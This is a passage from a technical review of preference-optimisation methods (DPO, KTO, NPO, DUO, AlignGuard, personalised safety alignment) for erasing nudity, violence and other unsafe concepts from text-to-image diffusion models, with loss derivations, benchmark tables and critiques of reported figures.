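Result B has the same loss as result A, although in B the model has become worse at both images. The loss depends only on the difference between the two error changes, so training can lower it by making the model slightly worse at the safe image and much worse at the unsafe one.

The KL penalty in the original objective covers every image the model might generate, but in the final loss the reference model appears only in the errors on the two images in a pair. This wouldn't matter with unlimited data and perfect training, because the model would reach the exact solution. But when the training data is a few hundred pairs about nudity, the loss doesn't measure how well the model still draws dogs or beaches. Park and colleagues found that the built-in penalty preserved too little and added a separate one.

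Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed something like result B in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on general human preferences. The difference between the errors on preferred and dispreferred images moved in the intended direction, but both errors rose. With longer training, the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. *PrefPI* (2026) describes a similar problem with Diffusion-DPO outside image generation, where training could lower the loss by raising the error on dispreferred examples without improving the preferred ones.

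*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that the same thing happens in language models, where the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can both fall while the gap between them grows. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Razin and colleagues consider this catastrophic only when the lost probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning. In erasure, the comparable failure would be for probability to move from both images in a pair to other unsafe images. The loss would not reflect this shift.

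Pairs of very similar examples may make the problem worse. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, explain why in their work on video generation. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make the preferred and dispreferred examples more probable. A DPO step moves the weights along $g^+ - g^-$, which changes the log-probability of the preferred example roughly in proportion to

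$$\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-$$

If $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, this is $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, so the preferred example becomes less probable. With a cosine similarity of 0.4, it would be $1 - 0.8 = +0.2$.

Erasure pairs usually show the same scene with and without the target, so the two images' gradients probably point in similar directions. It is less clear that the gradient from the unsafe, dispreferred image would be larger. Liu and colleagues use a real video as the preferred example and expect the model to fit it well already, whereas both images in an erasure pair usually come from the model. But the gradient grows with the error, so raising the error on the unsafe image could make its gradient the larger one as training continues.

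### Protecting the preferred image

Liu and colleagues add a penalty, $\lambda\max(0, \Delta(x^+))$, to the difference inside the loss. The penalty applies only when the model does worse than the reference on the preferred example. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 500$, it would raise the loss for result B from 0.049 to 0.313 and leave result A unchanged. In their video experiment, the error on preferred clips stayed close to or below the reference model's with the penalty, but rose well above it late in training without the penalty.

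Fu and colleagues instead shrink the dispreferred image's gradient when it would harm the preferred one. They multiply it by

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{g^+\!\cdot g^-}$$

with a maximum of 1, and leave it alone if the two gradients don't conflict. In the example with a cosine similarity of 0.9, any factor up to $1/1.8 = 0.56$ would protect the preferred image. The setting $\mu$ adds a safety margin. Fu and colleagues calculate the factor from gradients at the network's output, which adds almost no training time but makes the protection approximate. It also holds only for small steps.

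On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the modified method beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 67.9% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores. However, this used $\mu = 0.9$, which cuts the dispreferred gradient to at most a tenth of the calculated limit. Fine-tuning the model on only the preferred images did about as well, scoring 0.2838 on HPS v2, a model of human preferences, against 0.2827 for the modified method. On the larger SDXL model, fine-tuning did worse than no training, so the dispreferred images evidently helped there. Fu and colleagues didn't test erasure, which relies heavily on the dispreferred gradient to suppress the target. Shrinking that gradient might protect the safe image but leave more of the unsafe content.

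In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the damage to the squared error, which treats every direction of change alike, whether it leads to another realistic image or an unrealistic one. To illustrate this, they trained a small diffusion model to generate points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then to prefer the right half. DPO and two related methods moved the points to the right but left many off the circle. Wang and colleagues' method, APO, penalises errors more heavily in directions where the reference model's prediction is most sensitive, and its points stayed close to the circle. On image benchmarks, APO won more than 60% of comparisons with existing methods on average.

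### Training without pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single images labelled as desirable or undesirable. Its name comes from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted it to diffusion models. For each image, training maximises

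$$\sigma\big(w\,[\,r_\theta(x) - r_0\,]\big)$$

where $w$ is +1 for a desirable image and −1 for an undesirable one. The implicit reward $r_\theta$ corresponds to $-\beta\Delta(x)$ in the notation used above, and the reference point $r_0$ is an average over unrelated images.

KTO scores the two results in the worked example differently. With $\beta = 500$ and $r_0 = 0$, the scores for the two images add up to 1.00 before training, 1.61 for result A and 1.11 for result B. But result B still scores higher than the untrained model, because the score for the undesirable image rises more than the score for the desirable one falls. KTO was also one of the methods that left points off the circle in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

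For erasure, KTO would let a developer train on images that a detector had already sorted, without making a safe version of each unsafe image, but the developer would lose the guidance that matched pairs provide.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only examples of what the model should forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, created it for language models by dropping the preferred term from DPO. Translated into noise-prediction errors, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

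$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta(x^-))\big]$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, which raises the error on the unwanted examples without limit. PromptGuard's loss term for unsafe images works this way, although it trains only a token. When Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a whole language model, its general abilities quickly collapsed and it began to produce gibberish.

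NPO reduces the weight on each example as the model forgets it. At $\beta = 500$, an error increase of 0.010 reduces the weight on an image to about 1.3% of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, a test of forgetting invented authors, methods based on NPO were the first to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half the data. The best results came from adding a second loss on material the model should keep.

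An image model would probably need a similar addition, since NPO has no safe image to learn from.

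## Erasing with pairs of unsafe and safe images

Most of what a picture of a naked woman in a forest contains is harmless, including the trees, the daylight, her face and the photographic style. A model trained to forget the whole picture would get worse at drawing all of these. Methods that train only on unwanted images, such as NPO, have this problem. DUO pairs the unsafe picture with one of roughly the same woman in the same forest, but dressed, and trains the model to prefer the safe one. *Putting a stop to dangerous imagination* (2025), a plain-language account by NAVER Cloud, the company behind DUO, explains that the unsafe image shows the model what to remove and the safe one shows it what to keep.

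This can work because each DPO training step moves the weights along the difference between the two images' gradients. The contributions of features that both images share largely cancel, so the model learns mainly from what differs. If the images are poorly matched, it also learns unintended preferences. For example, if the unsafe image shows a naked person in a forest and the safe one a clothed person on a beach, the model learns to prefer beaches as well as clothes.

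### Making the safe twin

The obvious way to make a pair is to swap a word in the prompt, but this can also change parts of the image that should stay the same. For example, a developer could generate "a naked woman in a forest" and "a dressed woman in a forest" from the same starting noise. The changed word alters the noise predictions from the first step, and every later step builds on the altered picture. By the end, the woman may have a different face or pose, and the forest may have different trees. The loss doesn't distinguish these accidental differences from the intended one.

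Park and colleagues therefore start from the finished unsafe image and edit it with SDEdit, the tool that PromptGuard also uses:

1. The original model generates an image from the prompt "naked", with a guidance strength of 7.5.
2. SDEdit adds noise to the image, up to 0.75 of the full noise schedule.
3. The model removes the noise again, with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt, at the same guidance strength.
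4. NudeNet checks both images. If it finds no nudity in the first or some in the second, the developer generates them again.

The noising step mixes the latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

With Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard schedule, stopping at 0.75 gives about $0.24\,z_0 + 0.97\,\epsilon$. The rough layout survives even this much noise, because noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes and areas of colour. The bare skin would survive too if there were much less noise, while much more would have the model drawing a new picture and bring back the problems of swapping words.

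Nobody ranks the images. The one made with the safe prompt counts as preferred, so the developer's choice of words decides what the model learns to favour. Park and colleagues used these prompts:

| Target | Prompt for the unsafe image | Prompt for the safe image | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | naked | dressed | 256 |
| Blood | a man, bleeding | a man, in comfort | 64 |
| Suffering | a man, suffering | a man, enjoying | 64 |
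| Guns | a man, with a gun | a man, with peace | 64 |
| Horror | horror | comfort | 64 |

"Dressed" describes what should replace bare skin, but "with peace" gives little indication of what should replace a gun, so the negative prompt is probably mainly responsible for removing it. The violence pairs are also narrow, since the only subject in three of the four sets is a man.

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* builds its pairs in the same way and uses them to erase people's identities as well as nudity.

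### A penalty on pure noise

Because DPO's built-in penalty preserved too little, Park and colleagues added a second term:

$$L_{\text{DUO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_T)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_T$ is pure random noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two models make the same prediction for that noise and grows as their predictions diverge. The paper prints it inside the brackets of the DPO term, where the minus sign in front would reward divergence, but the surrounding text makes clear that the penalty should be added.

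The penalty applies only to pure noise because it would work against the erasure at lower noise levels. There, the latents contain parts of a picture, and DPO removes unsafe features by making the model worse at predicting them. Holding those predictions fixed would preserve the features. Pure noise contains no picture, so the penalty conflicts little with the DPO term. The penalty needs no additional images, only two more noise predictions per training step.

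The penalty's weakness is that it directly constrains only the very start of generation. It restrains later steps only indirectly, because they use the same weights. The first prediction strongly influences an image's layout, so the penalty should do especially well on a measure that compares the original and edited models' images from the same starting noise. Park and colleagues use such a measure, one minus LPIPS, to score preservation.

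Their ablation suggests that the penalty's benefit is wider than this. At a low $\beta$, models trained without the penalty produced unrecognisable images from everyday captions, while models trained with it still produced plausible ones. The penalty improved preservation a good deal at similar defence success rates. The effect was smaller at a high $\beta$, which already holds the model closer to the original.

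### What the training changes

Park and colleagues train a rank-32 LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a batch size of 4. The learning rate is $3\times10^{-4}$ at $\beta = 100$, and their scaling rule lowers it to $6\times10^{-5}$ at $\beta = 500$.

Like ESD-u, DUO does not train the cross-attention layers. Training them would let the model lower the loss by ignoring particular words, and an attacker could then look for other words with the same effect.

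DUO's published loss contains no prompt, and its noise predictions depend only on the noisy latent and the time step. But Xie and colleagues describe DUO as training the model to favour the safe image when the user's prompt names the target. The network needs some text input to run, and an empty prompt would fit the equations best. If training used an empty prompt, the erasure would respond to what is forming in the image, whatever the user typed.

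Because violence proved too varied for a single LoRA, Park and colleagues trained separate LoRAs for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged them. They also found training on violence less stable than training on nudity.

Publishing DUO's LoRA alongside the original weights offers no protection, because users can easily leave the LoRA out. Park and colleagues advise applying the method before releasing the weights and combining it with other safeguards, such as filtered training data or a checker for generated images.

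### How β changes the nudity results

The main tests attack the edited model in three ways. Two use adversarial prompts prepared without access to the model's weights, 95 in one set and 200 in the other, and the third uses the weights. Park and colleagues trained DUO at $\beta$ values of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and compared it with ESD, UCE and SPM.

The older methods were easy to bypass, but DUO reached a defence success rate of nearly 90% against all three attacks. It also preserved the original model about as well as SPM, the best baseline on that measure. Against another attack, which uses the model's weights, DUO had the best trade-off of the four methods.

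A lower $\beta$ erases more and preserves less. Past a certain point, the model's other abilities fall sharply with very little gain in safety. Park and colleagues recommend $\beta = 500$ against attackers who can't see the weights and $\beta = 250$ against those who can. The figure of nearly 90% therefore describes two different models. A developer who releases the weights has to choose one, and the more heavily edited model is the sensible choice. The gap between the DUO models in Shin and colleagues' tests also shows how much the setting matters.

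NAVER Cloud exaggerates when it writes that the model "cannot generate harmful content" however someone phrases the prompt, since one image in ten still contains nudity at a defence success rate of 90%.

The edited model produced completely corrupted images under the attack that uses the weights, but not under the adversarial prompts. A corrupted image counts as a successful defense because the detector finds no nudity in it. That is reasonable for safety, but a high score doesn't show that the model has learned to draw a dressed person instead. Park and colleagues report that they could hardly block the attack that uses the weights without pushing the output far from realistic images.

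### Ordinary images

The next table shows how well each method preserved images for 30,000 everyday captions. The stronger DUO setting has the lower $\beta$.

| Method | FID, nudity erased | CLIP score, nudity erased | FID, violence erased | CLIP score, violence erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.52 | 30.95 | 13.52 | 30.95 |
| ESD | 14.07 | 30.00 | 16.87 | 29.44 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 30.89 | 14.04 | 30.74 |
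| SPM | 14.05 | 30.84 | 13.53 | 30.93 |
| DUO, milder | 13.65 (β = 500) | 19.88 as printed | 13.37 (β = 1,000) | 30.78 |
| DUO, stronger | 13.59 (β = 250) | 30.84 | 18.28 (β = 500) | 30.18 |

The CLIP score of 19.88 is almost certainly a misprint. A real fall of 11 points would mean that the images had little to do with their captions, but the more heavily edited model scores 30.84, and the milder one's FID barely changed. Park and colleagues also describe DUO's scores as comparable to those of the other methods, which a score of 19.88 would not be.

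With that correction, erasing nudity barely worsened DUO's scores on these two measures. The differences in FID between the methods are too small to rank them.

DUO needs few pairs. When Park and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,024, defence improved noticeably up to 64 pairs, but more pairs didn't clearly improve the trade-off. They also repeated the training with four random seeds and got similar curves. A developer could therefore prepare the data for a new target quickly, if the original model can generate both the unsafe image and a convincing safe counterpart.

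Park and colleagues report that DUO also removed nudity and preserved unrelated images on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. FID improved slightly, from 21.83 to 21.26 at $\beta = 500$ and 20.49 at $\beta = 250$. The paper gives no scores for ESD, UCE or SPM on this model, so the test doesn't show whether DUO is still the best choice. Stable Diffusion 3 also processes text and image together in shared attention layers, so a developer can't separate the two just by leaving the cross-attention layers alone.

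### Violence

DUO was less effective at blocking violent images than nude ones, though it still had a better trade-off than the baselines. Park and colleagues think this is because violence is more abstract and complex. The broad question they asked GPT-4o may also have contributed, because it can lead GPT-4o to count an edited image as a failure even when no violence is left in it.

FID is also more sensitive to $\beta$ for violence than for nudity. Lowering $\beta$ from 1,000 to 500 for violence raised FID from 13.37 to 18.28, worse than any of the baselines. For nudity, lowering it from 500 to 250 made no visible difference. A developer who wants stronger protection against violent images therefore has to accept clearly lower quality in ordinary ones.

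The paper is inconsistent about which value of $\beta$ suits which attack. Its text pairs $\beta = 500$ with the adversarial prompts and $\beta = 1{,}000$ with the attack that uses the weights, but its comparison of similar-looking concepts reverses the pairing. The reversed pairing fits the nudity recommendations and the measured amounts of change. The released code, NAVER Cloud's *DUO* (2024), uses 500 for nudity and 1,000 for violence in its examples.

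### Two outside tests of nudity erasure

Later tests of DUO produced very different results. In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) took a DUO model with nudity erased and ran two attacks that use the edited model's weights. The attacks succeeded 7% and 6% of the time. The DUO model's FID was 17.56, compared with 17.04 for the original model. These results support the claim that DUO can resist strong attacks without much harm to ordinary images.

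*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) reports much less favourable results for DUO. On 931 I2P prompts, DUO's unlearning accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 85.4% for RECE, a method that builds on UCE. Their FID scores were almost the same, at 15.2 and 15.0. An attack on the DUO model apparently succeeded 98.3% of the time.

These results can't describe the same model under the same test. One likely reason is a difference in $\beta$, since a DUO model on the cautious side of the bend keeps its image quality but leaves much of the nudity in place. The prompts and the rules for counting an image as nude may also differ. Because DUO produces a different model for each $\beta$, a defence rate is hard to interpret unless $\beta$ is reported with it.

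### Ketchup, jam and other things that look alike

DUO suppresses visual features, so it can also affect harmless things that share them. Park and colleagues tested this with prompts for men and women after erasing nudity, and for red foods after erasing violence. The table gives the average LPIPS over 128 images per prompt, where lower numbers mean less change.

| Erased | Prompt | ESD | UCE | SPM | DUO, milder | DUO, stronger |
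|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Woman | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Nudity | Man | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Violence | Ketchup | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Violence | Tomato sauce | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Violence | Strawberry jam | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

SPM changed ketchup, strawberry jam and tomato sauce less than either DUO model did. NAVER Cloud writes that DUO preserves ketchup and strawberry jam "far better than alternative methods", which is true compared with ESD and UCE. The standard deviations are large, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, but they measure the spread between individual images. The scores are averages over 128 images, so SPM's lead of 0.07 on tomato sauce and jam is unlikely to be chance, though its lead of 0.03 on ketchup could be. However, SPM protects much less against attacks, so it preserves these foods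 better partly because it erases less.

More worryingly, at the stronger setting, which is recommended for public weights, DUO changed pictures of women by 0.55, nearly as much as ESD did, but pictures of men by only 0.20. Some of the changes may have been useful, if the original model sometimes drew women undressed without being asked to. FID on everyday captions did not reflect the difference between women and men.

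Park and colleagues acknowledge that erasure may degrade unrelated concepts that look too much like the target. They suggest adding similar concepts to the paired data, but leave this for future work. One version might pair an image of blood with an otherwise identical image of ketchup, so that both are red and the model has to learn from subtler differences. But this would also teach the model to draw ketchup where it used to draw blood, and the developer would need to think of every look-alike in advance.

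### When the target is one person or one cat

The same problem is harder when the target closely resembles things the model should keep, as a particular face resembles other faces. Nguyen and colleagues tested DUO on several such targets using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often each target appeared with ordinary prompts and after each of the two attacks.

| Erased | Ordinary prompts | First attack | Second attack | FID |
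|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer (a dog breed) | 3% | 68% | 63% | 17.11 |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 67% | 60% | 17.11 |
| Golf ball | 3% | 60% | 63% | 16.99 |
| David Beckham | 2% | 73% | 66% | 17.41 |
| Elon Musk | 3% | 71% | 65% | 17.34 |
| Adam Lambert | 1% | 75% | 70% | 17.21 |

The erasure looks almost complete with ordinary prompts, but under attack the target comes back in most images, at rates not far below the unedited model's 71% to 94%. SuMa, which redirects the model's learned representations of the target to a similar but more general concept, kept the success rate of both attacks below 20%, with FID between 17.8 and 18.7.

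Nguyen and colleagues blame the image pairs, because editing "naked" into "dressed" changes an image obviously, while editing "Grumpy Cat" into "cat" hardly changes it. They show that attention maps differ clearly between a naked and a dressed woman but not between the two cats. A few maps don't prove much, but the explanation fits how DPO learns. DPO subtracts the gradient for one image from the gradient for the other, and when the images are nearly the same, their gradients are too, so little remains.

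The amount of editing may matter too. The DUO models in this table have almost the same FID as the original model's 17.04, while the DUO model with nudity erased had an FID of 17.56. A lower $\beta$ might have made the models more resistant to the attacks but done more damage to other images. Each target has only one DUO result, so the extent of that damage is unknown.

A more obvious difference between the paired images doesn't solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues edited "Grumpy Cat" into "Grumpy Dog", the model also began to draw other cats as dogs, because the unsafe images showed a cat and the safe ones a dog. Erasing only Grumpy Cat would require a safe image of a different cat in the same scene, similar enough that the model still draws other cats as cats, but different enough for it to learn from the pair.

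Nguyen and colleagues instead suggest using the two methods for different targets, because SuMa works poorly on nudity. They first erased Elon Musk with SuMa and then nudity with DUO. Attacks meant to elicit nudity from the resulting model succeeded 4% and 3% of the time, and FID rose to 18.94.

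## Extending preference-based erasure to many harms, individual users and fast models

Park and colleagues chose DUO's prompts themselves, and violence alone required four sets of image pairs and four LoRAs. Repeating this process would be slow for a company that wants to block hundreds of concepts. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the prompts and trains on 723 harmful concepts. The method was first released as SafetyDPO, and some later papers still use that name.

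### A language model writes the pairs

The training data, called CoProV2, come from an automatic process:

1. Start with a list of 723 harmful words and phrases, such as "homicide", in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.
2. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, an open language model, writes captions of up to 15 words that contain the listed word and describe something offensive.
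3. A language model rewrites each caption to remove the harm.
4. The image model that needs protection generates one image from each caption. The image from the safe caption counts as preferred.

This produced 23,690 pairs of captions, of which 8,000 were kept for testing. The instructions include examples for ambiguous words, such as "gun", where a gun beside a puddle of blood is a good caption and children playing with toy guns is a bad one. An older collection, CoPro, used the same list of concepts, but its captions often led to harmless pictures. The new instructions raised the share of flagged images from 23% to 43%.

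The images in Liu and colleagues' pairs match less closely than those in DUO's. Park and colleagues edit a finished unsafe image, whereas Liu and colleagues generate two images from two captions. They aim for minimal differences between the captions, but in their rewriting instruction they request "a very positive statement" and allow the safe caption to mean the opposite of the unsafe one. The two images may therefore differ in mood, people and setting as well as in the harm. These accidental differences probably average out better over thousands of varied pairs than over DUO's 64.

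The loss applies DPO to each pair twice:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-\mid c_{\text{unsafe}}) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-\mid c_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $x^+$ is the safe image, $x^-$ is the unsafe one, and the two $c$ variables are the captions. The first term trains the model to draw the safe image even when the caption asks for the unsafe one. On its own, this term rewards the model for ignoring captions. The second term counters that by also training the model to draw the safe image when the caption describes it.

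### What to draw instead of the harmful image

A chatbot usually refuses a harmful request. The closest equivalent for an image model is a blank picture, so Liu and colleagues tried a black image as the preferred answer. They also tried the unsafe image with a warning sign on top. In the table, "flagged" is the share of images from unsafe prompts in which Q16 or NudeNet finds something inappropriate.

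| Preferred image for an unsafe caption | Flagged | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image, first loss term only | 16% | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Paired safe image, both terms | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Training with the paired image left a third as many flagged images as training with the black one, and did much less damage to ordinary pictures. This fits how DPO learns from the difference between two images. A black square shares nothing with a street fight, so it pushes the model away from the street, the people and the daylight as well as the violence. The warning sign has the opposite problem, because the preferred picture still contains everything harmful underneath the sign. Training with it preserved ordinary images slightly better than training with the paired image, but erased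 less.

The second loss term improved safety as well as image quality. Without it, the flagged share more than doubled.

### One expert for each harm

Liu and colleagues found that training on all the concepts together worked less well as they added more. They think this is because harm depends on context, such as whether a knife appears in a kitchen or in a scene of harassment. They therefore train a separate rank-4 LoRA, which they call an expert, for each of the seven categories. Each takes about two hours to train on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 hours for SDXL.

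The experts were less specialised than their name suggests. The hate expert did best overall, leaving an average of 14% of images flagged across the seven categories. It beat the sexual-content expert on sexual content (11% against 16%) and the self-harm expert on self-harm (16% against 25%). No expert did worse on self-harm than the one trained for it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features such as blood. PromptGuard's safety tokens overlapped in a similar way.

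Running seven LoRAs together can make them interfere with each other, so a procedure called Co-Merge combines them into one of the same size. It feeds 100 unsafe prompts to the model with each expert in turn and measures how strongly every unit in the LoRA responds. For each unit $j$, it then keeps the version from the expert $m(j)$ that gave the strongest response most often:

$$m(j) = \arg\max_i\; \#\{k : \text{expert } i \text{ has the largest } |L_i^j(p_k)|\}$$

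$L_i^j(p_k)$ is the response of unit $j$ in expert $i$ to prompt $p_k$, and # counts the prompts. If the violence expert has the strongest response at unit 12 on 40 of the 100 prompts, and no other expert has the strongest response there on more prompts, the merged LoRA takes unit 12 from the violence expert.

The merged LoRA left 7% of images flagged and beat every expert in every category. A single LoRA trained on all the data left about 20% flagged. The paper reports its average as 16%, but that can't be right, since none of its seven category scores is below 16% and four are above 20%.

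It is less clear why merging helps so much. Liu and colleagues argue that different units handle different harms, but the experts work about equally well outside their own categories, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Co-Merge also favours whichever unit responds most strongly, so the merged LoRA may make a stronger edit than any expert does. Image-quality scores could test this, but the comparison of experts doesn't include them. Plain averaging of the seven LoRAs left 14% flagged and preserved ordinary images a little better than Co-Merge, with an FID of 69.83 against 70.96. TIES, an existing merging method, was nearly as safe as Co-Merge, with 9% flagged, but raised FID to 79.79.

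### How well AlignGuard works

The main comparison uses CoProV2's test prompts and two sets of prompts written by people, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion.

| Model and method | CoProV2, flagged | I2P, flagged | Unsafe Diffusion, flagged | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 72.98 | 29.61 |
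| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| SDXL, original | 49% | 31% | 47% | 68.90 | 35.60 |
| SDXL, AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% | 75.20 | 34.67 |

AlignGuard was the safest method on all three sets, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it had the best image quality of the four. Image quality fell more on SDXL, where FID rose by 6.3. These FID values are much higher than DUO's partly because Liu and colleagues used 3,000 captions instead of 30,000, and small samples inflate FID.

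The older methods received only the seven category names as targets, while AlignGuard trained on thousands of captions and images. When Liu and colleagues gave the older methods all 723 concepts, UCE left only 2% of the CoProV2 images flagged, but its CLIP score fell to 3.06 and its FID rose to 245, so its images were no longer usable. ESD-u's images also degraded, with an FID of 117. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of scale, but it doesn't show which loss is better, and it omits DUO, the closest competitor.

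AlignGuard also protected against concepts outside its training list, cutting the share of flagged images from 41% to 6% on 8,000 prompts about 200 such concepts. The higher rates on human-written prompts suggest that a prompt's style matters more than whether its topic was on the list. Four attacks that search for innocent-looking prompts produced flagged images 7% to 12% of the time against AlignGuard, compared with 21% to 43% against ESD-u.

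The evidence that AlignGuard needs so much data is weaker. When it was trained on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of CoProV2, the shares of images flagged were 10%, 16%, 17% and 7%. Training on a tenth of the data worked better than training on half of it, although Liu and colleagues describe a steady benefit from more data. The CLIP score was about 27 for all three smaller sets and 32 for the full one. This jump looks more like a difference in the training runs than an effect of the amount of data.

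For open releases, Liu and colleagues recommend adding the merged LoRA to the original weights and publishing only the combined weights. Users then can't remove the protection by leaving out a file, and generation takes no longer than before.

### When people disagree about what is safe

Raters often disagree about which images are safe, but AlignGuard assumes that everyone prefers the safe image. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that ratings of generated images differed by age, gender and ethnicity, with women more sensitive to harm overall. Raters from varied backgrounds flagged images reflecting social biases that experts had called safe, and accepted some violent images that experts had called unsafe. Disagreement was generally lower for sexual and violent images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents DIVE,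 a dataset in which raters score from 0 to 4 how harmful an image is to them and, separately, how harmful they think others would find it.

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train one model to apply different limits for different users. The researchers argue that a single standard can't suit both a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy and a parent protecting a child. Their method, PSA, takes a description of the user along with the prompt.

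The users in their dataset, Sage, are simulated. Lei and colleagues sampled 1,000 combinations of age, gender, religion, and physical and mental health. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, then guessed which kinds of content each person would ban or allow. It also wrote an unsafe prompt and a safe rewrite for each concept, and the image model FLUX.1-dev drew both. The preferred image depends on the prompt and the user:

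- For a safe prompt, every user prefers the safe image.
- For an unsafe prompt in a category the user bans, the safe image is preferred.
- For an unsafe prompt in a category the user allows, the unsafe image is preferred.

For tolerant users, the training therefore pushes the model towards the harmful image, which is the reverse of erasure.

### How a profile enters the model

A language model condenses each profile into one or two sentences about the user's sensitivities. A second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads these sentences, and the average of its final-layer vectors becomes the user embedding $u$. Storing it takes 16 KB. PSA freezes the image model and adds a second branch to each cross-attention layer:

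$$Z' = \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_u, V_u)$$

Both branches use the same queries from the image, but the second gets its keys and values from the user embedding through two new matrices. Only the second branch is trained, with the Diffusion-DPO loss. This branch adds about 6% to the time per image.

If the user's profile enters as the one averaged vector that Lei and colleagues describe, every location in the image receives the same addition, whatever is forming there. A softmax over a single key always gives that key a weight of 1, so the queries have no effect. Lei and colleagues say that sharing the queries lets the branch match the user's limits to features in the image, but with a single vector, later layers would have to determine where to apply the change.

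Lei and colleagues tested the range of behaviour with five profiles. The most permissive is a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content, and the strictest is a five-year-old girl for whom all seven adjustable categories are banned. The table gives the share of images flagged on Sage's unsafe prompts.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 58.0% |
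| AlignGuard, retrained on Sage | 43.0% | 46.5% |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| PSA, middle profile | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| PSA, strictest profile | 20.3% | 9.6% |

The user profile makes a large difference on SDXL, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 most of the reduction happens whatever the profile is. There, the permissive profile removes about half of the flagged images despite banning almost nothing, and switching to the strictest profile removes only another five points.

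The permissive profile also improved SDXL's image quality, raising its score on HPS v2.1, a model of human preferences, from 0.284 to 0.302. Lei and colleagues attribute this to relaxing overcautious limits, but the original SDXL has no such limits. A more likely reason is that they trained PSA on images from FLUX.1-dev, which they chose for its higher image quality.

Lei and colleagues report that AlignGuard left 36.3% of images flagged on CoProV2 prompts, far more than the 7% that Liu and colleagues report for the same base model in the AlignGuard paper. The retraining used Sage instead of CoProV2, and other settings may have differed too, so PSA's lead over AlignGuard is hard to interpret.

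### Does the model follow the user's wishes?

In a more direct test, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each image suited a particular user. An image passed only if it contained nothing from the banned categories and clearly showed any allowed content that the prompt requested, so blocking everything counted as failure. On SDXL, PSA passed 68.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the original model. The best alternative, AlignGuard combined with a language model that rewrote each prompt to suit the user, reached 57.2%. For profiles that weren't in the training data, PSA's rate was 65.2%. Three human experts agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 84% of 120 cases.

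PSA is clearly better than rewriting prompts on this test, but it still fails on about one image in three. That failure rate may be acceptable for matters of taste, but it would be poor for a parent relying on the filter.

Lei and colleagues also trained versions with only part of the profile. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rate was 51.2% with only the lists of banned and allowed categories, 38.4% with only demographic details, and 64.3% with both. The demographic details may have helped partly because GPT-4.1-mini had inferred the preferences from them. With real people, they might be much less useful for predicting preferences.

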